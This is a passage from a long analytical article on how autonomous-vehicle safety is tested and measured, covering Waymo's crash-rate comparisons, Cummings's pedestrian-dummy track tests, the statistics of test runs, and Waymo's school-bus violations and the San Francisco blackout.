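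Developers therefore have to test each manoeuvre separately, including those that take up little driving time. Pulling over had already gone badly wrong for Cruise in October 2023. One of its cars ran over a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its lane, stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, as Koopman recounts in other posts on his blog.

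Waymo could have found the low score without driving. If engineers set the scores by type of object, a reviewer could read the whole table in an afternoon and should notice the low score for utility poles. If a neural network produces the scores, engineers could run it on recorded images of poles, trees, bollards and walls and look at the lowest ones. Neither check depends on anybody thinking of this particular alley. Waymo dates the affected systems from March 2022, so it may have had about two years to run these checks. NHTSA had also noticed a wider pattern, and in the week of the recall it asked for more information about Waymo collisions with stationary objects, according to The Washington Times (2024).

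Koopman thinks the reviewer's table is more likely. He suggests, while calling it speculation, that the software correctly recognised a utility pole and then looked up a setting, probably made by hand, that treated hitting one as acceptable. The mistake would then apply to every utility pole. Waymo's wording is more consistent with a learned score that varied with the image. The company lists the low score as a condition that has to be met, which would hardly be necessary if every pole always had one. Either way, the crash also required a map without an edge and a planner that would drive at an object with a low score, so "AI failure" describes at most part of what happened.

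### Cummings's inflatable pedestrian

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (September 2026), Cummings described a track test of cars in automatic driving mode with nobody's hands on the wheel. She said the cars had approached an inflatable dummy at 40 mph "a couple hundred times", and that one system on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian. The speed, the dummy and the number of runs match an experiment in *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment* (Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang, 2022). If that is the test she meant, the cars were 2021 models, so the result is weak evidence about cars on sale in 2026.

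The cars had driver assistance, not an ADS. Adaptive cruise control held the speed and automatic steering held the lane, while a test driver remained responsible for everything else. Both models asked the driver at intervals to touch the wheel, so "hands-free" describes how the researchers drove more than what the systems allowed. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, on two crashes of Ford cars into stationary vehicles, explains that some newer systems permit hands-free driving but the driver still has to watch for hazards. Fortune (2026) reported that the NTSB's vice chair, Michael Graham, said there were no clear US government safety standards for such systems.

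The researchers rented six cars, three each of two models that they call A and B. On a closed track in North Carolina, each car drove towards a six-foot inflatable figure in jeans and a long-sleeved shirt. An operator pulled the figure across the road on a rope at 5 feet per second, starting when the car was 350 feet away. Each car made about 20 runs with normal lane markings and 20 with degraded ones, to test whether degraded markings affect pedestrian detection. All the runs were in bright daylight.

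Model A did not warn the driver, brake or otherwise show that it had detected the dummy in any of its 120 runs. Model B displayed a pedestrian icon in 122 of 123 runs and braked in 103 of them. In three runs a Model B car sped up with the dummy in front of it, each time on the normal lane markings. In 63% of Model B's runs the icon was the only alert, with no sound, so a driver looking elsewhere would not have noticed it.

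The three Model B cars also differed from one another. B1 and B2 braked almost every time, while B3 braked in a little over half of its runs and detected the dummy roughly 100 feet later. With normal lane markings, B3 detected the dummy at 104 feet on average. A car braking at 7 m/s², the limit Uber had set, needs about 75 feet to stop from 40 mph, so B3 would have had half a second to spare on an average run. Its latest detection came 13 feet from the dummy, too close to stop from that speed.

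The researchers designed every run as a near miss, which makes the braking results hard to interpret. At 40 mph a car covers 350 feet in six seconds, and in that time the dummy moves 30 feet and ends up about 10 feet to the right of the middle of the car. Even a car that never braked would miss it, and none of the cars hit it. A system that detects the dummy and correctly predicts that it will be out of the way doesn't need to brake. B3 often detected the dummy only after it had crossed the car's path, which may be why B3 braked less.

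The zero detections for Model A are open to a similar objection. The researchers counted detections by what the car displayed or did, and their description of Model A's screen mentions only the vehicle and the lane markings. If the screen cannot show pedestrians, a Model A car could detect the dummy, calculate that it would clear the path, and give no outward sign. I would not expect that to happen all 120 times, since Model A also gave no sign when the dummy was directly ahead, but the lack of a sign does not prove that the car failed to detect the dummy. The mannequin in the federal test has the radar signature of an adult, whereas Cummings and colleagues report no such calibration for their rubber dummy. A system that requires radar to confirm what the camera detects might reject it.

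The three accelerations alarmed the researchers, who note that they happened in the best possible conditions. A function in Model B may explain at least some of them. It slows the car for an obstacle and returns to the set speed once the obstacle has moved away. In B3's case, the car detected the dummy at 219 feet, braked at 171 feet and accelerated at 92 feet, as it would if the software had registered the road as clear too early. The forward collision warning that followed suggests that the software then corrected this. If so, the fault may lie in a hand-written rule about when to resume speed, or in the estimated path that the rule depends on, and training on more pictures of pedestrians would not fix it. Nobody outside the manufacturer can tell, because the experiment treats each car as a closed box.

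### What five runs can hide

A shorter test would probably have missed the accelerations, whatever their cause, because they occurred in only 2.4% of Model B's runs. At that rate, the chance of seeing none is 88% in five runs and still 23% in 59 runs.

An unreliable system can also pass a small number of runs by chance. If a system detects a dummy 80% of the time and the runs are independent, it passes five runs out of five about one time in three ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). To show 95% reliability with 95% confidence, a tester needs 59 runs without a failure, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. If one run fails, the tester needs 93 runs in total.

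Official and consumer tests of automatic braking have used far fewer runs. NHTSA's original rating test, which used a dummy car, called for seven runs of each scenario and passed a vehicle that succeeded in five. IIHS's first test of automatic braking averaged five runs at each speed. The table shows how often systems of different reliability would pass under three rules.

| Success rate in a single run | Passes 5 of 5 | Passes at least 5 of 7 | Passes 59 of 59 |
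|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 23% | Almost never |
| 80% | 33% | 85% | Almost never |
| 90% | 59% | 97% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 77% | 99.6% | 5% |
| 99% | 95% | Almost always | 55% |

The five-of-seven rule is lenient, since a car that fails one run in five will usually pass. But requiring 59 clean runs would fail a car with 99% reliability almost half the time, and would take days of track time for each scenario. Rating tests are also meant to compare cars and push manufacturers to fit and improve a function. A few runs can do this quite well when the differences between cars are large, but a pass is misleading if someone treats it as a measure of reliability.

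Repeating tests also leaves less track time for varying them. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* added pedestrian braking to the agency's ratings, and cars have improved on the standard scenarios but still have trouble in other conditions. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American motoring association AAA, reports that cars avoided the dummy in 60% of night-time runs, up from none in 2019, with large differences between models. High-visibility clothing did not reliably help. Greg Brannon of AAA told Streetsblog USA (2025) that these systems do not react to it as a human driver does, which matters a great deal to people who repair cars at the roadside. AAA wants NHTSA to add more night-time tests, including some with dummies in high-visibility clothing.

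A tester with 60 runs available could repeat one scenario 60 times or run twelve scenarios five times each. Repeating a run on a track can reveal something new, because the light, the rope and the car's position change slightly each time. Model B's behaviour varied across runs that were meant to be nearly identical. It seems better to start with twelve scenarios, then repeat any scenario in which a car does something odd many more times.

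The tester should also use more than one car, because extra runs in one car cannot reveal differences between cars of the same model. *Driver Alerting in ADAS-Equipped Cars* (Cummings and Bauchwitz, 2023) found that cars of the same model alerted drivers differently on a highway, and Cummings and colleagues suggested that badly calibrated cameras might explain differences of this kind. A tester who had rented only B1 or B2 would not have learned that another Model B car might detect the dummy 100 feet later.

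## Waymo's crash record: what miles driven can and cannot show

A track test can show that a car fails to detect a pedestrian, but not how often such failures hurt people in ordinary traffic. To find that out, researchers divide a fleet's crashes by the miles it has driven and compare that rate with human drivers' rate. Waymo's results are the best evidence that current development and testing can work. Its driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers do, and researchers outside the company have reached the same conclusion.

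### Two comparisons with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It estimates that average human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the same distance in the same places. Its cars had about 180, or 82% fewer. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval of 79% to 85% for the reduction. Waymo's cars had only about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, against an expected 58. That is a 95% reduction, but because the count is so small, the interval is wider, from about 85% to 99%.

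The reduction varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 Waymo expected from human drivers, and seven with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those in the human benchmark.

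Waymo's own staff produced those figures. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, which is funded by car insurers, compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. The comparison was difficult mainly because companies had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, even a car scraping its underside while entering a car park, whereas human drivers do not report about half of their crashes to the police.

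The three researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions. They removed duplicates and anything that was not a crash on a public road with the vehicle in automated mode, which left 736 crashes. They then asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
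|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Side impact or angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Running into the car ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
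| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

A ratio of 0.32 means 68% fewer crashes per mile. In the last three rows, the interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no difference. The only strong evidence for pedestrians and cyclists comes from Waymo itself and is based on five times the mileage.

The IIHS study takes both its mileage and its crash descriptions from Waymo, so it is not completely independent of the company. It is still valuable because the researchers chose a different definition of a crash and a different group of human drivers to compare with.

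### How the choice of benchmark affects the result

In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark is 1.27. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For the IIHS figure, Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment and used the whole urban area, including Oakland. They also counted fewer of Waymo's injury crashes because they left out cases such as those in which a person complained of pain and then drove away. The two methods put Waymo's reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco at 90% and about 76%.

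Weighting the human benchmark by district accounts for where a fleet drives. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, describe how one fleet moved into busier areas as it went from early testing to a commercial service in San Francisco. Human drivers in those areas crash over 30% more often than the county average. A company that tested in quiet suburbs and used a city-wide benchmark would look safer than it is.

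Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, a smaller change than one might expect. The IIHS study's judgements about which crashes were reportable matter more. As a check, Teoh and colleagues found that the federal records mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had judged not reportable, 42% of the "maybes" and 68% of the clearly reportable ones. Applying these percentages to the driverless Waymo crashes gives about 83 crashes instead of 64, and a reduction of 59% instead of 68%.

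Speed limits are harder to correct for. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slow streets are probably less severe, though these streets may also have more junctions and parked cars per mile. Correcting for speed limit and time of day would require knowing how many miles people drive at each limit and at each hour.

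Newer cars have better safety equipment, which could also make Waymo's record look better. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims across 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than human-driven models from 2018 to 2021, so vehicle age explains very little of the difference.

Empty cars explain rather more of the drop in injuries, because they have no driver or passenger to injure. No one was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the share of crashes that injured someone in driverless and human-driven cars, and attributed about 42% of the gap to empty vehicles. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%. This answer is convincing, and it makes the airbag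 figure a better measure than the injury figure.

The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This makes it appropriate for estimating what happens when a Waymo replaces an average driver, but beating it doesn't show that the cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person. Together, these biases could noticeably reduce Waymo's safety advantage, but they seem unlikely to eliminate it.

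### The California crashes of 2021 to 2023

Cummings and Bauchwitz reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Identifying Research Gaps through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis*, a study of more than 200 California crashes between December 2021 and November 2023. They estimated about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles for Waymo, up to 3,000 for Cruise and up to 4,000 for Zoox. Average human drivers had 224 non-fatal crashes over the same distance on non-interstate roads, and ride-hailing drivers had nearly 1,400. The truckers' magazine Land Line reported these figures in *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025). Cummings told the magazine that Waymo was at best on par with ride-hailing drivers, which made it about four to six times as dangerous as the average driver.

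This contradicts the IIHS result only because the rates measure different things. The companies had to report nearly every contact, and Teoh and colleagues judged only 18% of the incidents Waymo reported serious enough for a police report. Counting only those lowers Waymo's rate from 1,000 to 180 per 100 million miles. The human figure of 224 also appears to count crashes rather than vehicles in crashes, so a collision between two drivers counts once. Waymo says the average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so 224 crashes would mean about 400 crashed vehicles per 100 million miles. That is almost exactly the human rate IIHS found, and Waymo's 180 is less than half of it.

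The comparison with ride-hailing drivers is probably fairer if the ride-hailing figure includes minor crashes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used Uber drivers as one of its benchmarks and found a similar ranking. Waymo was below the human crash rate and Cruise was well above it, so the good results apply to Waymo and not to driverless cars in general.

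The uncertainty in the rate comparisons comes mainly from the number of crashes in the smaller fleet, and the total miles people drive hardly matter once that total is large. Land Line described the comparisons as not statistically significant and pointed out that automated cars had driven few miles compared with the trillions that people drive. For the companies with dozens of crashes, however, chance cannot explain gaps of this size. The mismatch in definitions is a better reason to set the rates aside, as Cummings did before she turned to causes.

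She and Bauchwitz sorted the crashes into perception failures, planning failures, cases in which another vehicle hit the automated car from behind, and unexpected actions by other road users. Failure to detect an object accounted for only about 10% of the crashes. In nearly half, the automated car was hit from behind, and nearly a third followed an unexpected action by another road user. If the categories do not overlap, planning failures can account for only about a tenth.

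The category of unexpected actions is the most useful one for a tester. It includes crashes with drivers who ran red lights. In another case, the automated car detected a car backing out of a driveway, then hit it without slowing or sounding its horn. In others, the automated car hit a door that someone had just opened after parking. A competent city driver expects cars to back out of driveways and parked cars' doors to open. The automated cars could detect these hazards, so better perception alone would not have helped. They seem to have lacked a requirement to drive defensively, much as Uber's software in Tempe had no requirement for handling pedestrians away from crossings.

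Reports of disengagements, in which a test driver or the system switches off automated driving, also suggest that perception is not the main weakness. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) attributed 24% of California's disengagements in 2022 and 2023 to prediction, 21% to planning and 17% to perception. But test drivers often take over as a precaution, so disengagements are weak evidence about what causes crashes.

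California's crash data can be incomplete too. A comparison on Koopman's blog, Safe Autonomy, found that 31 of the 39 Cruise crashes in the federal database were missing from the state's. Seven of those 31 involved an actual or possible injury.

### Rear-end crashes and phantom braking

Phantom braking means braking hard for something that is not there. Cummings suspects that it contributed to many of the rear-end crashes, even though companies tend to blame the driver behind. Phantom braking does happen. ISO gives the example of a car that brakes because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. When Cummings's study came out, NHTSA was investigating Zoox cars that had braked suddenly before other vehicles ran into them. She also warns that the consequences would be far worse with a heavy lorry at motorway speed.

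Her main statistic does not show how common phantom braking is. She found that rear-end crashes made up about twice as large a share of crashes as they do among human drivers, but that share also rises when other kinds of crash become rarer. In the IIHS data, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 13 of 64 crashes (20%), compared with 11% for human drivers, yet Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile. Land Line reported that about half of the crashes she studied involved a car detecting an object that did not exist. This is so close to the share of rear-end crashes that somebody may have counted every rear-end crash as phantom braking.

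Even a large set of crash reports may not show whether the automated car contributed to a crash. Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, used a language model to extract information from 970 California crash reports from 2014 to 2026. In 266 of them, or 27%, another vehicle hit a stopped automated car from behind. Some of those cars were presumably waiting at a red light, while others may have braked for no reason and stopped just before the impact. Speed data would help distinguish these cases, but 76% of reports omitted the automated car's speed and 88% omitted the other vehicle's. Manufacturers also write the reports, and in 83% of them they blamed the other road user. Alam and colleagues advise against using such sparse reports to work out detailed causes.

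Jang used federal data to test indirectly for phantom braking. In rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, automated cars hit another vehicle only about 12% as often as they were hit, while for human drivers the two are equal. Abrupt braking could produce such a ratio by causing automated cars to be hit more often. Jang found no sign of this, because automated cars were stationary at the moment of impact in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. But a car that is still braking when it is hit is not stationary, so this result does not rule out phantom braking.

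Some stops fall between braking for a phantom and braking for a good reason. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* describes a Waymo in Phoenix that braked for a cat, after which several cars ran into it and one another. The cat was real, but a driver behind might not have expected such a hard stop. A cautious, legal stop in an unusual place could have the same effect.

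Developers could measure phantom braking without waiting for crashes by using their recorded sensor data to check whether anything was in the road at each hard stop. A rate of unexplained hard stops per thousand miles would settle much of the dispute. Waymo's rear-end injury crashes, including any caused by phantom braking, are 48% below the human benchmark. Cruise and Zoox have no comparable result.

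### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's mileage is barely enough to draw conclusions. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out the necessary distance in *Driving to Safety* (2016). US roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet without a single death needs

$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

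to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than that. Scanlon and colleagues give the 2024 rate as 1.20, which reduces the distance to 250 million miles. To show a rate below half the human one, the fleet would need 500 million.

Waymo had passed 250 million miles by June 2026, with one death. Understanding AI reported that a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another car hit the motorcycle. With one death, the upper bound on the death rate is $4.7/n$ and the distance needed is about 390 million miles. The death is counted even though the Waymo apparently did not cause it, because the human rate includes such deaths too.

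A national average is also a poor benchmark for city streets. In the IIHS data, human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. Human drivers with the same average rate would be in one or fewer over that distance about 2% of the time, two or fewer 6% of the time, and three or fewer 15% of the time. Whether Waymo's result is statistically significant could therefore depend on one or two crashes.

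Waymo does not report deaths separately, and it acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on them. For now, its reduction in serious injuries is the better evidence. That reduction suggests that deaths will also be lower, since the same kinds of crash cause both.

### New software, rare failures and missing mileage

Waymo's 271 million miles combine many software releases, so a good record for earlier releases is only partial evidence about the next one. The company replies that researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, as in studies of automatic braking across several manufacturers, and that splitting the miles would leave too few crashes to analyse. Waymo approves each release through separate tests, not the crash record. More than four-fifths of the miles were driven after 2024, so the total mostly reflects recent software.

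That fairly answers whether Waymo has reduced crashes overall, but a release that made the cars less safe could go unnoticed in pooled figures. Suppose a new release drives 10 million miles. At Waymo's average rate, it would have about seven injury crashes. If the release doubled that rate, the increase to about 13 might just be noticeable. It would probably have no serious-injury crash at either rate. The faulty Cruise release that led to the bus crash was on the road for only ten weeks.

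The same question applies to new vehicles and places. In 2026 Waymo was preparing driverless service in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and had begun supervised driving with a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. Waymo's published comparison covers five older service areas and excludes motorways.

A low average crash rate can also hide a serious fault. If some unknown condition caused one additional serious crash every 100 million miles, Waymo's reduction in such crashes would fall only from 95% to about 90%. The figures exclude dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash, such as Waymo vehicles illegally passing stopped school buses. A single event can matter more to the public than the average. Teoh and colleagues note that Uber's and Cruise's programmes were each shut down because of one crash.

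Waymo argues that its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly meet difficult situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and could not have such low crash rates if they handled them badly. This reasoning is sound for situations that come up every week, but the crash record is little evidence about a condition that has occurred twice or never. For these rare conditions, Waymo relies on its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The crash record can test the safety case for such conditions only after the fact.

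Finally, researchers can assess only the companies that publish their mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and Scanlon and colleagues knew of no company except Waymo that had released enough data on its deployed fleet. A company with a good record has more reason to publish, so other companies' records are probably worse than Waymo's.

Jang compares the mix of crashes, which doesn't require mileage data. In this comparison, left turns across traffic and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers', but the method cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often overall. Waymo accounts for most of the driverless crashes in the sample, including 455 of 456 under the stricter of Jang's two definitions of driverless.

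Developers largely agree on this point, at least in public. Waymo supports the IIHS proposal for fuller reporting, which would include miles by month, location and type of operation. The industry's trade association has proposed a national data repository, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, but the legislation has stalled in Congress. Other companies could publish their mileage now, as Waymo does, because federal rules don't prevent it.

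## Waymo's school-bus violations and the San Francisco blackout: problems found only in service

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, and that December they blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut. Waymo's crash record shows neither problem, and both became known only after the cars entered service.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

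In Texas, drivers in both directions must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm (a stop sign that swings out from the side) is out, unless the bus is across a divided highway. Georgia's school buses use the same signals. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and down the other side (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar earlier incidents were highly likely.

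Austin's school district had an unusually good record of such incidents because it has had cameras on all its buses since 2016.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software it later blames, and deploys it widely by mid-September |
| 22 September | The Atlanta incident |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix in all affected cars |
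| 20 November | Austin's school district, with 19 violations on record, asks Waymo to stop driving at school times |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 1 December–14 January 2026 | Austin records six more violations |
| 23 January | The NTSB announces its own investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles |

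Waymo explained the violations in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the stop arm was still out.

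The priority-vehicle feature predated the August release and had not caused this behaviour before. As in Uber's software, the problem came from how one stage used another's output. Waymo does not say whether the new prediction method was learned, though it may well have been. The fix gave staying still for an active school bus priority over getting out of the way, which sounds like a rule change.

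Waymo's monitoring of its own fleet worked fairly well. It detected the first known event without relying on a citation, and engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The first cars received the fix six days after a safety committee approved it.

The August release probably doesn't explain every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations by 20 November. The district's count began in the first week of school, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Atlanta's schools recorded at least six violations between May and December, according to NewsNation's *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus incidents*, and any that happened before the release on 20 August must have had another cause.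 Waymo later worked with the Austin district to study the lighting patterns of stop arms, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). This suggests that its cars may also have had trouble recognising when a bus's signals were active.

Human drivers break this law often. Austin had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations since August, and Waymo accounted for a tiny share of them, though presumably also for a small share of the city's traffic. Waymo told Axios that it believed the fix had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Checking that would require knowing how many stopped school buses each group meets.

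The district's police also compared Waymo with human drivers who had been cited. An assistant chief told Fox 7 Austin, for *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, that about 98% of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. The comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because a fleet meets far more buses than a single driver does. But a citation usually changes one person's behaviour, whereas Waymo can correct every car at once, and every car has the same fault until it does.

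### The remote agent who answered "No"

On the morning of 12 January 2026, two months after the fix, an empty Waymo in Austin met a school bus coming the other way on an undivided road. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and several human drivers went past the bus. The car sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all.

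School Bus Fleet's headline attributes the violation to human error, but the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The agent's answer was plainly wrong, but it matters a great deal whether the agent could see the stop arms clearly and how the question was worded. An agent could read it as asking whether the lights were flashing at that instant, and a strobing light is dark for part of every cycle.

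The design also made the agent's mistake more dangerous than necessary. A wrong "No" sends a car past children who are boarding, whereas a wrong "Yes" only briefly delays the passenger. Waymo could require two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, or have the car wait until the bus moves. Waymo stressed in a letter to Senator Ed Markey that remote staff do not drive the cars and that the cars can reject their suggestions (Interaksyon, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). In this case, the car stopped correctly by itself but then accepted a wrong suggestion.

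The November fix would not have prevented this violation if the car drove on only because of the agent's answer. Waymo had fixed the rule about blocking a bus, but a human could still release a car that was waiting properly.

### Checking a repair

Engineers would naturally check a repair by replaying the recorded failures through the new software. If the software still drives past the bus, the repair has failed. But a successful replay is weaker evidence when engineers built the repair around the same recordings, because it may work only in similar situations. A retrained network might learn to wait behind a bus in daylight but still drive on when it approaches one from a side street at dusk. Four directions of approach, three signal states, day or night, and other traffic either waiting or passing make 48 combinations, before the tester varies the bus or the road.

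A repair can also change behaviour elsewhere. In the August release, a change in prediction affected how cars behaved at school buses. The November fix made cars more willing to remain stopped, so Waymo needed to check what happens when an ambulance comes up behind a car waiting for a school bus. Tests involving only school buses would miss a new fault in that situation.

Statistical evidence takes longer to collect. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 encounters with stopped buses, all without a violation, to show with 95% confidence that the cars illegally pass fewer than one in 10,000. A single violation raises the number to about 47,000. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that its cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to Education Week (2026). He did not say how many of the buses had stopped for children.

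Suppose the fleet has 3,000 encounters with school buses a week. Collecting 30,000 encounters with stop arms out would take ten weeks if every bus had its arm out, but 100 weeks, or nearly three school years, if only one in ten did. Waymo could not have collected this evidence in the six days before it began installing the fix, so it had to rely on other tests and then monitor the vehicles in service.

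The results in Austin were poor at first. Community Impact (2025) reported that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November assuring the district that it had updated the software. Some of the cars involved may not yet have received the update, which took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet. That delay does not explain the six violations from 1 December to 14 January. Allowing for the holidays, this is roughly one per school week, compared with about 1.5 before. With so few violations, the data are compatible with no improvement or with a reduction of more than half.

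The rate may have fallen after that. In March, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the district had issued 25 tickets since August, equal to the 19 earlier violations plus the six later ones. If each violation led to one ticket and the district issued tickets promptly, Austin recorded no violations between mid-January and early March. At one a week, it would have recorded seven or eight. This is fairly good evidence of an improvement, though the improvement came two months after the fix.

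NHTSA still had doubts in November 2026. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In Austin's public record, most incidents happened before that date, so NHTSA is probably counting many from elsewhere. The agency keeps its total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

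The fix may have lowered the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. But a recall is meant to remove the defect. If the later incidents have the same cause, the repair was inadequate, and if they have other causes, it was too narrow. NHTSA is investigating both possibilities, and its query is not a finding against Waymo.

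Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, though school is out for much of the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it. The first event that Waymo traced to the August release did not lead to a citation. Waymo could largely settle whether the improvements worked by publishing how many stopped buses its cars encounter each month and how many they pass.

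Waymo could also have kept its cars away from school buses until it had better evidence. The district asked it to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and Waymo refused. The pause would have been expensive, and in November Waymo could reasonably have believed it had solved the problem. By January that belief was harder to defend, and avoiding streets with bus stops during those hours would have cost less than a full pause.

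In 2026 Waymo did restrict its service over other faults. According to NHTSA's acknowledgements of two separate recalls, Waymo tightened its weather limits after cars drove into standing water, and limited freeway driving because of a problem with closed construction zones, while it developed fixes. Rivers (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, partly because they did not stay stopped for police hand signals. This seems much like the school-bus problem, in which a car stops correctly and then moves too soon, although the cause may be different.

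### The blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits at the junction for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller outages.

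In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that the first signals failed at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. It said that requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume at about 5 pm. Agents took longer to answer, so some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began to park the cars or call them back to its depots.

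Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. The count can include cars stuck in ordinary traffic, so not all of these stops were at dark signals. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day.

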